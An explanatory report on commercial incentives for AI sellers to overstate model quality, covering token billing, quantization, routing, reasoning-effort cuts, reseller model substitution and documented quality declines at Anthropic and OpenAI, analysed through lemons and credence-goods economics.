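# Commercial incentives to misrepresent AI product quality, and whether fraud enforcement deters it

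## What does misrepresenting AI quality mean?

A company misrepresents the quality of an AI product when it leads buyers to expect something different from what they get. Most of these products are large language models, programs that write text or computer code in reply to a request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest sellers. Their leading models are closed, meaning customers use them through the seller's servers and have no access to the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Customers also see little of how the model's answers are produced.

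Advertised quality is what the seller's marketing, pricing page or model name leads a buyer to expect. Delivered quality is what the buyer receives over the period they pay for. The gap between the two can be trivial or large, and it can arise without anyone lying.

### How AI companies sell access

Most individuals buy a subscription, a flat monthly fee for using a chatbot or a programming assistant. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The fee buys a usage allowance, but nobody can state exactly how many messages it covers. Long documents and hard problems use it up faster. On some plans, OpenAI's work and coding tools have both a five-hour and a weekly allowance, and the subscriber needs some left in each. OpenAI puts the five-hour allowance on its cheaper Plus plan at 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model line, and calls such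 ranges "estimates, not guaranteed message counts".

Businesses and programmers more often buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The seller charges by the token, a piece of text that in English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million tokens the model returns. A 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens, so it costs about four cents.

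That price covers only the visible answer. Many models first work through a problem in writing, and the customer pays for this reasoning at the output rate although it doesn't appear in the answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured four OpenAI models of the time and found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every answer token. At the low end of that range, and at $40 per million tokens, the four-cent answer costs about a dollar in total.

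Sun and colleagues point out that a seller could exploit this in two ways. It could bill for more tokens than the model generated, or it could generate them with a cheaper model than the one on the bill. Leaving aside charges for outside tools, their formula for the extra profit comes to

extra profit = (tokens billed × value of a token from the promised model) − (tokens generated × value of a token from the model that ran)

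Suppose a seller charges $10 per million tokens and bills a customer for 1.2 million. It actually generated only 1 million, using a cheaper model whose tokens are worth $2 per million. The seller collects $12 for $2 worth of service. Of the extra $10, $2 comes from the inflated token count and $8 from using the cheaper model. This calculation shows how a seller could gain from misrepresentation, but it isn't evidence that any company has done this.

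### What can change while the name stays the same

The seller decides what customers get under a product name, including the **model version**. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give it a more measured tone, but kept the name. One name can also cover several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "GPT-6" runs GPT-6 Sol at four thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at a fifth, and customers who had chosen "Latest" were moved to GPT-6 automatically. A new version may be cheaper to run as well as better. OpenAI charges half as much per token for GPT-6 Sol as for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though list price is only a rough guide to running cost. Users notice a change in the model's manner, or find that an instruction that worked last week now fails.

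**Numerical precision** is harder to see. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which needs 140 gigabytes and at least two 80-gigabyte chips at 16 bits, but only 35 gigabytes and one chip at 4 bits.

How much speed 4-bit weights add depends on how busy the chip is. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the public measurements for mid-size open models. With one request at a time, 4-bit weights made one model 2.12 times as fast, because the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and smaller weights arrive sooner. With 256 requests at once, they made another model only 2% faster, because each fetch serves all the requests and arithmetic becomes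 the bottleneck. A busy seller using this method therefore saves mainly on memory.

The loss of quality is usually small. In the same collection, 8-bit versions lost at most 0.77 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Most 4-bit versions lost between 0.4 and 1.6 points on that exam, and up to about 4 on school mathematics. Larger models seem to lose less. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 4-bit format lowered the score of a model with 375 billion weights by 0.6 points and that of a model with 32 billion by 1.1, in tests with short prompts. A user would notice nothing in a single conversation, but might get a few more wrong answers over a few hundred calculations. All these figures come from models that outsiders can run themselves, whereas only the seller of a closed model knows its precision for certain.

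**Routing** means sending different requests to different models. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, software chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, and smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. Routing could save a lot of money. OpenAI's ChatGPT rate card lists GPT-6 Astra at five times the price of GPT-6 Sol.

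The risk is that a router misjudges which questions are hard. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) simulated a router that kept a question on a small model when that model was confident and otherwise passed it to a larger one. This beat random choice in reading comprehension and in sorting texts by topic. It barely beat random choice on questions of knowledge and reasoning, because the small models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The models tested had 1 to 4 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Users of commercial routers would probably still get some fluent, confident answers to hard questions that are wrong.

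A seller can tell users when it sends their requests to a different model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 hand certain requests about hacking or biology to the less capable Opus models, with a notice and a label on the answer. The notice doesn't always reach the user. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, Cursor, another company's programming tool, still showed such requests as Fable 5, and the switch appeared only in the usage or billing breakdown.

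Routing becomes model substitution when the seller names and bills for one model but answers with a different or cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that sellers might do this to save on chips or to move requests off an overloaded model.

**Reasoning effort** is a setting that controls how much computation a model spends before it answers. Under a flat subscription, the seller saves money when the model uses fewer reasoning tokens, whereas under API billing it earns revenue from each one. Lower effort also brings faster answers, so a cut can benefit some customers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives long delays as the reason. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed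 the change in April.

A seller can save money by using the **system prompt**, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation, to ask for shorter replies. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Users may notice curt replies or careless work.

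The quality of a model's answers also depends on the surrounding software, including the program that runs the model on the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested identical weights on six such programs. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on one program and 61.9% on another. This was the largest gap, and the spread stayed below six points in 17 of 20 comparisons. Faster software gets more answers out of each chip, and a user cannot tell a poor setup from a poor model.

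**Usage limits** control how many answers a subscriber gets without changing the answers themselves, and lowering them directly saves computing. In the autumn of 2026, some subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT plan had twice the limit of others paying the same price. OpenAI then canceled a reduction it had announced and raised the lower limit to match the higher one. A subscriber who reaches a limit early can't easily tell whether OpenAI lowered it or their own work used more of it that week, and OpenAI says its support staff can't investigate this for personal plans.

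### Five kinds of claim

Take an invented company, Larkspur, which sells a model called Larkspur Max for $30 a month. Its website could make five kinds of claim about quality:

1. Which model answers: "Every reply comes from Max, our largest model."
2. How capable it is: "Max solves 90% of university physics problems."
3. How reliable it is: "Max is up and running 99.9% of the time."
4. How much use the price includes: "500 messages a week."
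5. Whether a feature exists yet: "Max books your flights for you," when the booking tool is still a prototype.

Buyers can check some of these far more easily than others. A subscriber can count messages, log outages and try to book a flight. Checking the physics score requires a proper test under stated conditions, and buyers can barely tell from outside which model they are using. The fifth kind overlaps with AI washing, the practice of exaggerating or inventing what AI does in a product. A sixth kind of statement, such as "our smartest model ever", is too vague to test, and the law mostly doesn't penalize such puffery.

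### Four causes of a gap

Suppose customers test Larkspur Max and it solves 78% of the physics problems instead of 90%. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The first is deliberate deception. Larkspur's managers know that most requests go to a smaller model that scores 78%, and they keep the old figure on the website because it sells subscriptions.

Another is selective presentation. The 90% is a true result, but Larkspur got it at the highest effort setting, and subscribers get medium by default. Test conditions like this can change a score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the same mathematics problems while varying only the maximum length of its replies. It scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. Real sellers also choose favorable conditions, and they may disclose them. In a note under its benchmark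 table, Anthropic states that scores show each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted. A buyer who reads the table but not the note may expect the same scores at every setting.

Misrepresentation can also result from an undisclosed change. Larkspur's score was accurate at launch, but three months later the company quantized the model and lowered the default effort without updating its website. The boundary of this category is unclear because a change can be partly disclosed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to stronger models. OpenAI had recorded the change in its release notes, where few customers look. Anthropic went further in June 2026. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts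 that the company had mentioned in a technical document that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building advanced language models, without notifying the user when this happened. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible.

The last case is honest error, where a bug has damaged Larkspur's answers and nobody there has noticed. Claude Code had such a bug in the spring of 2026. A change that was meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once kept clearing it at every turn, which made the tool forgetful. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests had not caught the bug.

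The customer sees 78% in every case. The cases differ in what the seller knew, when it knew, and what it told buyers, and most of the evidence for that is in internal messages and server logs. A case can also change category. Larkspur's error is no longer honest if its engineers find the bug and the company keeps advertising 90% without fixing it.

Gaps of this kind can lead to legal action against the seller. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive practice, customers can bring a class action (a lawsuit a few people file on behalf of many with the same complaint), and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The seller's knowledge matters most in a criminal case, where prosecutors must generally prove intent to defraud.

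## Why might an AI seller gain from overstating quality?

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market where sellers know whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon") and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what the average car is worth to them. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so they withdraw, which lowers the average quality and therefore the price buyers will pay.

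In Akerlof's example, used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, but buyers can't tell good cars from bad. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their car below $1,000 offer it for sale. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

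An AI company that spends more on each answer faces a milder version of this problem. If customers can't tell its answers from those of a cheaper setup, they won't pay extra for them, so the company has less reason to spend the money. But AI sellers are mostly well-known companies that want repeat business. A car's quality also usually stays the same over a few days, while an AI product's may not. Sellers can change the product after the sale, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which deals with AI agents that advertise their abilities in open networks, points out that an agent's quality depends on the task and drifts over short periods.

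### What buyers can find out

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). After a car repair, for example, a driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

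The five claims on the website of Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, fall into different categories. Flight booking is a search quality if Larkspur offers a free trial, and otherwise an experience quality. So are the message allowance and the uptime. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

Capability is an experience quality for users who can judge it after using the product, and a credence quality for those who can't judge it even then. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026) models the first case. Neither the seller nor the user knows beforehand how often the LLM will succeed on that user's tasks. The user learns by using it, and the seller has to infer the result from whether the user buys again. This assumes that users can recognize a right answer, which someone asking about an unfamiliar point of law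 may not be able to do.

Even users who can recognize a wrong answer may take a long time to learn that a seller has overstated quality. If Max solves 78% of physics problems instead of the advertised 90%, a student who tries ten problems has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nine or more correct answers.

Which model answers is close to a pure credence quality. It resembles whether eggs are organic: the buyer knows what they want but can't see whether they got it. How much reasoning a question needs is more like the car repair, because the seller both judges the need and supplies the remedy. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, name three ways a mechanic can take advantage of this, and each has a counterpart in AI:

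- **Overtreatment** is replacing parts that were fine. An AI seller could run long reasoning on an easy question and bill for it.
- **Undertreatment** is a repair that doesn't fix the car. An AI seller could send a hard question to a model too weak for it.
- **Overcharging** is billing for a filter the mechanic never changed. An AI seller could bill for tokens the model never generated, or for a model that never ran.

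As with reasoning effort, billing by the token rewards overtreatment and a flat fee rewards undertreatment.

### When honesty pays

A seller can have a reason to deliver quality that buyers can't judge in advance, because it wants them to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this reason is strong enough. They assumed that no court enforces the promise and that managers care only about money. A firm that cheats saves the cost of quality once. Its customers then find out, tell everyone else, and never buy from it again on trust. Honesty pays when

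present value of profit from future sales > one-time gain from cheating

If the price only just covers the firm's costs, and it could recover those costs by closing down, the left side is zero and the firm always cheats. Buyers who want quality must therefore pay somewhat more than it costs to produce, and the firm stays honest because it doesn't want to lose this premium. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached the same result and added that the premium repays sellers for building up a reputation in the first place. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives the lowest price at which a seller stays honest:

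price = cost of high quality + r × (cost of high quality − cost of minimum quality)

Here r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to judge the product. If buyers observe the true quality only with some probability, r is divided by that probability. The premium must therefore be larger when a cut in quality is harder to notice or takes longer to discover.

Suppose Larkspur also sells a basic plan for $20 a month. Serving a customer as promised costs $15 a month, which leaves $5 of profit. Some customers leave every month for ordinary reasons, and money received later is worth less than money received now. If together these amount to a discount rate of 5% a month, the future profit from one customer is worth $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100 today.

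Larkspur could save money by quietly moving requests to a smaller model. Some customers would notice in any given month, and some of those would leave. Honesty pays when

share who notice × share of those who leave × $100 > monthly saving per customer

| Case | Monthly saving | Share who notice | Share of those who leave | Future profit lost | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | 10% | 50% | $5 | Honesty |
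| Larger saving | $8 | 10% | 50% | $5 | Cheating |
| Harder to notice | $3 | 2% | 50% | $1 | Cheating |
| Harder to switch | $3 | 10% | 20% | $2 | Cheating |
| Large and obvious cut | $8 | 40% | 50% | $20 | Honesty |

These numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. In the starting case, 5% of customers leave each month because of the cut. That costs Larkspur $5 of future profit per customer, more than the $3 it saves. The result reverses if the saving is bigger, the cut is harder to notice, or customers find it harder to leave. The last row shows that a large saving doesn't help if too many people notice the cut. A seller that cared only about profit would look for cuts that few customers could detect.

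The table assumes that each customer finds out about the cut alone. If one of them published a convincing test, everyone might learn of the cut at once, as Klein and Leffler assumed. If half of all customers then left, Larkspur would lose $50 of future profit per customer, and none of the savings in the table would make up for this. Any fines or damages Larkspur expected to pay would add to the loss.

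### Paying by the token

Billing by the token creates a moral hazard, a situation in which one party can profit from actions the other can't observe. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Asked for the oldest city in the world, a model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could instead report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the customer twice as much for the same word.

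The customer can't check the token count on the bill because only the seller sees which tokens the model produced. The customer can split the text into tokens again in the usual way and compare the counts, but models sometimes split text unusually, so a mismatch doesn't prove the seller overcharged. When the model's reasoning is hidden, the customer gets none of that text or only a short summary of it, as *Token Inflation* (2026) reports of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

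One remedy is to make the seller disclose the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Sellers commonly bar a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, so a customer with these probabilities could contest a split of the text into tokens that the model would never have produced. A dishonest seller would then want the plausible split with the most tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

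The seller only needs a longer split, though, not the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that splits some tokens further, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true split if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts. With a small Llama model, the procedure overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from the tokens making up the top 99% of probability. That fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. Running the check cost less than the extra charges brought in.

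These results come from open models set to produce more random wording than usual, as people sometimes do for creative writing. They show that a seller could overcharge undetected even under a disclosure rule, not that any company does so. The gain is small at stricter settings.

Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller splits it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text leave the seller with nothing to gain from reporting a false split. A seller could convert its prices using the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters.

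The drawback is that computing costs still depend on tokens, so the seller's profit would vary from answer to answer. For a seller that had been earning a 20% margin, about 92% of the small Llama model's answers stayed profitable. The answers that lost money tended to be in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters.

Charging by the character also lets the seller raise the bill by making answers longer, and customers can't count the characters in reasoning they aren't shown. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a seller could covertly lengthen answers and found that all of them raised the bill substantially while the answers stayed about as useful.

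Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that a seller might risk its reputation and breach its own contract for a gain of a few percent. They point out that large, heavily regulated industries have done so, citing carmakers' falsified emissions data, and that a growing number of small companies with less reputation to lose sell access to models. The argument is more convincing for the small companies. A large seller that padded its bills by 2% would risk the profit from all its future sales, and its engineers would know about the padding.

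### Pressures in the AI business

Training a leading model is expensive, and the seller spends the money before the first customer pays. Suppose Larkspur spent $600 million on Max and expects a better rival within a year. At $5 of profit a month from each subscriber, it needs 10 million subscribers for a year to break even. Because the money is already spent, it makes a false claim more profitable only indirectly, by pushing sellers to price well above the cost of serving, which makes each additional customer worth more. An exaggerated claim at launch can bring in customers while there is still time to profit from them.

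Klein and Leffler's argument suggests that high fixed costs can also discourage a seller from overstating quality. If customers leave, the firm loses any money it can't recover by closing down. This includes the cost of training a model. A company can resell its chips, but the work that went into the model is worth little if nobody trusts the company selling it. The deterrent is weaker if the model would soon stop earning money anyway, for example because it will be obsolete in six months.

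**Scarce computing capacity** makes cheating more tempting. Larkspur's $3 saving is a fifth of what it costs to serve a customer. If Larkspur has no spare chips and people are waiting to sign up, the capacity it frees can serve 25 new customers for every 100 it already has. Those 25 bring in $500 a month, or $5 per existing customer. Larkspur can also replace anyone who leaves in annoyance with someone from the queue, so it loses less if customers notice.

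Suspicions of this kind followed Claude Code's decline in spring 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that the company was rationing computing power. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that the whole industry was short of computing power, but that the decline had specific technical causes. It has also said that it doesn't purposely degrade its models. A shortage gives a company a motive to degrade its models, but isn't evidence that it did. Anthropic did ration openly, by tightening usage caps at peak hours.

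Flat-rate plans create a different problem, because a heavy user can cost the seller more than they pay. At Anthropic's API price for Claude Fable 5.2, $20 buys 500,000 output tokens. That price presumably includes some profit, but serving a subscriber who uses a programming agent all day may still cost more than the subscription fee.

If a Larkspur subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $35 to serve, Larkspur loses $15 every month that person stays. Under the reputation argument, Larkspur then has no reason to keep that customer satisfied, unless it expects costs to fall or cares what the customer tells others.

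Sellers can also deal with this openly. Nolan reports that Anthropic showed some visitors a price page on which the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code. The company's head of growth called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. Anthropic also reportedly moved large business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. Pricing by use removes the motive to skimp on heavy users, but it brings back the problems of billing by the token.

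Benchmark scores get attention at a launch because buyers can compare them before paying, which partly turns an experience good into something like a search good. A company therefore has more to gain from a higher score than from an equal improvement in ordinary use, which customers discover slowly. It can raise the score honestly by making a better model, or it can choose favorable test conditions. Verma's test of reply lengths showed that these conditions can have a very large effect on the score. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* warns that any market that pays for reliability also rewards those who learn to look reliable.

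An AI seller may also gain by overstating quality to investors. In April 2026, Nolan put Anthropic's value at $380 billion and its revenue at $30 billion a year. A price of nearly 13 times revenue rests mostly on what investors expect the company to sell later, so a claim that raises those expectations can bring in money before any customer has tested it. When Anthropic went public that November, it ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

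High expectations can also restrain a company, since it has more to lose if someone exposes a false claim. Klein and Leffler found that a firm whose sales are growing needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because more of its profit lies in the future. A firm that expects to close soon has little future profit to protect, and no premium will keep it honest in its last sales. By this reasoning, a struggling AI company is more likely to cheat than a thriving one.

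### What pushes sellers toward honesty

Dissatisfied AI subscribers can cancel at each monthly renewal and switch to a competitor. During the Claude Code decline, several power users said publicly that they had canceled. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, had 4 million active users by then, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.5, on the day Anthropic published its explanation of the decline. Switching takes more work for a business that has built its own software around one model, because it has to retest its instructions on another.

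Businesses can more easily find out what they are getting. A company that buys 10,000 of Larkspur's $20-a-month subscriptions pays $2.4 million a year, so a $20,000 test of the product costs less than 1% of that. If the company doesn't like the result, Larkspur loses 10,000 subscriptions at once. For example, a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD said Claude Code had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of the tool's code.

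Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found them in 52% of tasks with Anthropic's newest model, compared with 51% for an older one and around 30% for OpenAI's models. Veracode measured this on its own tasks, so the results may not reflect what other users experienced. Published comparisons like this one give a company's rivals something to advertise, and give the company a reason to fix the problem.

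Anthropic responded to the pressure, but slowly. It released the first of the three changes behind the decline on March 4, 2026, and the last correction on April 20, almost seven weeks later. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. The company disputes that it lacked transparency. It later reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised to be more open about future changes. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers it lost.

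Expert customers protect ordinary ones only when both get the same product. A seller knows which accounts belong to large businesses and could give them better service.

Competition can also weaken a seller's motive to be honest. It makes it easier for customers to leave, but it also lowers prices, so the seller loses less when they do. Competition can even reward cheating directly. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a seller that charges half its rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens. It earns the same for each answer, but it looks cheaper and takes the rival's customers.

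Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these forces in a laboratory market with 936 people, some playing sellers and others playing buyers who couldn't tell what quality they needed. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Letting them choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided too little quality. Requiring sellers to charge for what they had actually provided had at most a minor effect. Only liability, a rule that sellers must provide quality that meets the buyer's need, clearly helped.

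Dulleck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2007) in which reputation and competition did much better. Buyers in that experiment could see after each purchase what quality they had received. Theory also suggests that markets for credence goods can work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows that buyers may be able to infer from prices and market shares whether a seller gains by cheating, and that honest markets are then possible.

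Laboratory games differ greatly from the AI business, where buyers share information and experts run tests. Still, the two experiments suggest that market pressure works better on outages, usage limits and obvious mistakes than on which model answered or how much reasoning it did. The honest-billing rule could fail for AI too, because a seller on a flat fee could pick a model too weak for the question even if every bill named the right model and number of tokens.

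## What gaps between promise and delivery have been documented?

The best evidence that buyers receive a different model from the one they paid for concerns resellers. The companies that make the leading models have admitted to faults and to cuts they announced late, but nobody has shown that any of them secretly swaps models to save money.

### Resellers

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in some countries, including China and Russia, and many students can't afford official prices. Unofficial sellers serve these users by getting access themselves and reselling it through their own servers, which violates the model makers' terms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since shut down.

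The researchers audited three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests for a model). To identify the model behind each endpoint, they used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one on sale. Three more matched the right model, but only loosely.

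Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not. It classified them correctly 96% of the time and wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

In four of the eleven mismatches, the endpoint matched a larger or newer model from the same maker, such as GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5 mini. A provider trying to cheat would have little reason to make that substitution. Four other endpoints matched small open models that cost little to run. Two matched the ordinary model of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead of its reasoning model, and the last matched what looks like an older DeepSeek version.

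The study describes three pricing schemes, with an example of each:

| Scheme | Sold as | Closest match | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | The same |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 times |

Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints that matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. A reseller charging GPT-5's price for GLM-4-9B would keep nearly all the money. But the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which such a small model should do far worse. In a second test, the statistical pattern of their answers also differed from GPT-5's. The resellers were probably not delivering GPT-5 as OpenAI sells it, but GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have written every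 answer, so the resellers may have mixed models. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as evidence of substitution, not proof, and draw no conclusion about what the sellers intended.

The largest loss of accuracy came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. All three services sold one that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. These endpoints answered about 37% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. On a test of legal reasoning, they scored at least 40 points lower than Google's service. The researchers suspect that the resellers switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. But the three medical scores were within a point of one another, so the services may instead have shared a supplier or a technical fault.

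Price did not predict the loss of accuracy, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 24 endpoints. Casual testing might not have distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from the real GPT-4o mini, since they scored 43% and 45% on a set of difficult science questions. The gap became obvious only on competition mathematics, where they scored 3% and 14%.

These results concern three resellers, not OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, whose own services were the baseline. The results fit Klein and Leffler's theory, since an anonymous seller that may soon close has little future profit to protect.

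Intermediaries can also misreport what they deliver because of how their software handles errors. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examined programs that pass requests between an application and the companies selling models. After an error, one program sent the request to a different provider and reported success. Because of another fault, customers paid for incomplete answers as if they were complete. By mid-October 2026, the programs' maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems reported to them.

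### Faults and cuts at the leading companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of periods when their products got worse:

| Period | Product | What happened | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 5, 2025 | Claude models | Some answers got worse | Three infrastructure bugs |
| Autumn 2025 | Codex | Users reported a gradual decline | Several small faults and changes in use |
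| January 10 to February 4, 2026 | ChatGPT | The "Extended" setting gave less reasoning than before | A mistake while lowering other settings on purpose |
| March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | A deliberate change to reduce delays |
| March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code | The tool forgot its earlier reasoning | A caching bug |
| April 16 to 20, 2026 | Claude Code | An instruction to be brief hurt the tool's code | A deliberate change whose harm tests had missed |

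In 2025, three bugs in the servers that run Anthropic's models caused performance problems in Claude. Users at first seemed to be seeing normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 for a month and grew worse in the final week, according to a company notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that the bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to that model at their peak. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, in a passage reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic*.

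The 2026 decline in Claude Code's quality affected the software around the models, but not the models themselves or the API. Users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In its April 23 account, Anthropic wrote that it had been investigating since early March but could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Its own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments made the caching bug harder to find, and the company took more than a week to identify the cause.

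Anthropic has denied ever degrading its models on purpose. Whether that denial covers the change in reasoning effort depends on what counts as the model. Anthropic chose medium effort even though its own tests had shown that this setting gave slightly less intelligent results. It disclosed the change in a message inside the product and let users switch back, but subscribers who dismissed the message got a weaker product. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, although most people kept the default.

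The caching bug was different because its effects were unintended. Besides making the tool forgetful, it stopped the system from reusing earlier work on the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected, which left them with fewer answers as well as worse ones. The repeated work probably also used extra computing power, so the bug is unlikely to have been an attempt to save money.

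OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI lowered the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times of GPT-5.2 on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It accidentally lowered "Extended" as well, and restored it on February 4. For those 25 days, users who selected "Extended" got less reasoning than the setting had previously provided. OpenAI didn't mention these changes in its January notes. It recorded them in a February 4 entry, along with a further deliberate cut to "Standard" on February 3. Shorter thinking also saves OpenAI money, but the notes give speed as the only reason for the cuts.

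An episode involving Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, comes closer to model substitution. In February 2026 a paying user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, and posted a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). The likely cause was a safety measure. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI sent requests to GPT-5.2 when its software detected signs of hacking, and that ordinary programming often triggered it. By April the product displayed a notice about the switch, but the February user evidently hadn't seen one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead let users choose whether to retry a delayed request with a weaker model, and promised that this control would not switch models silently.

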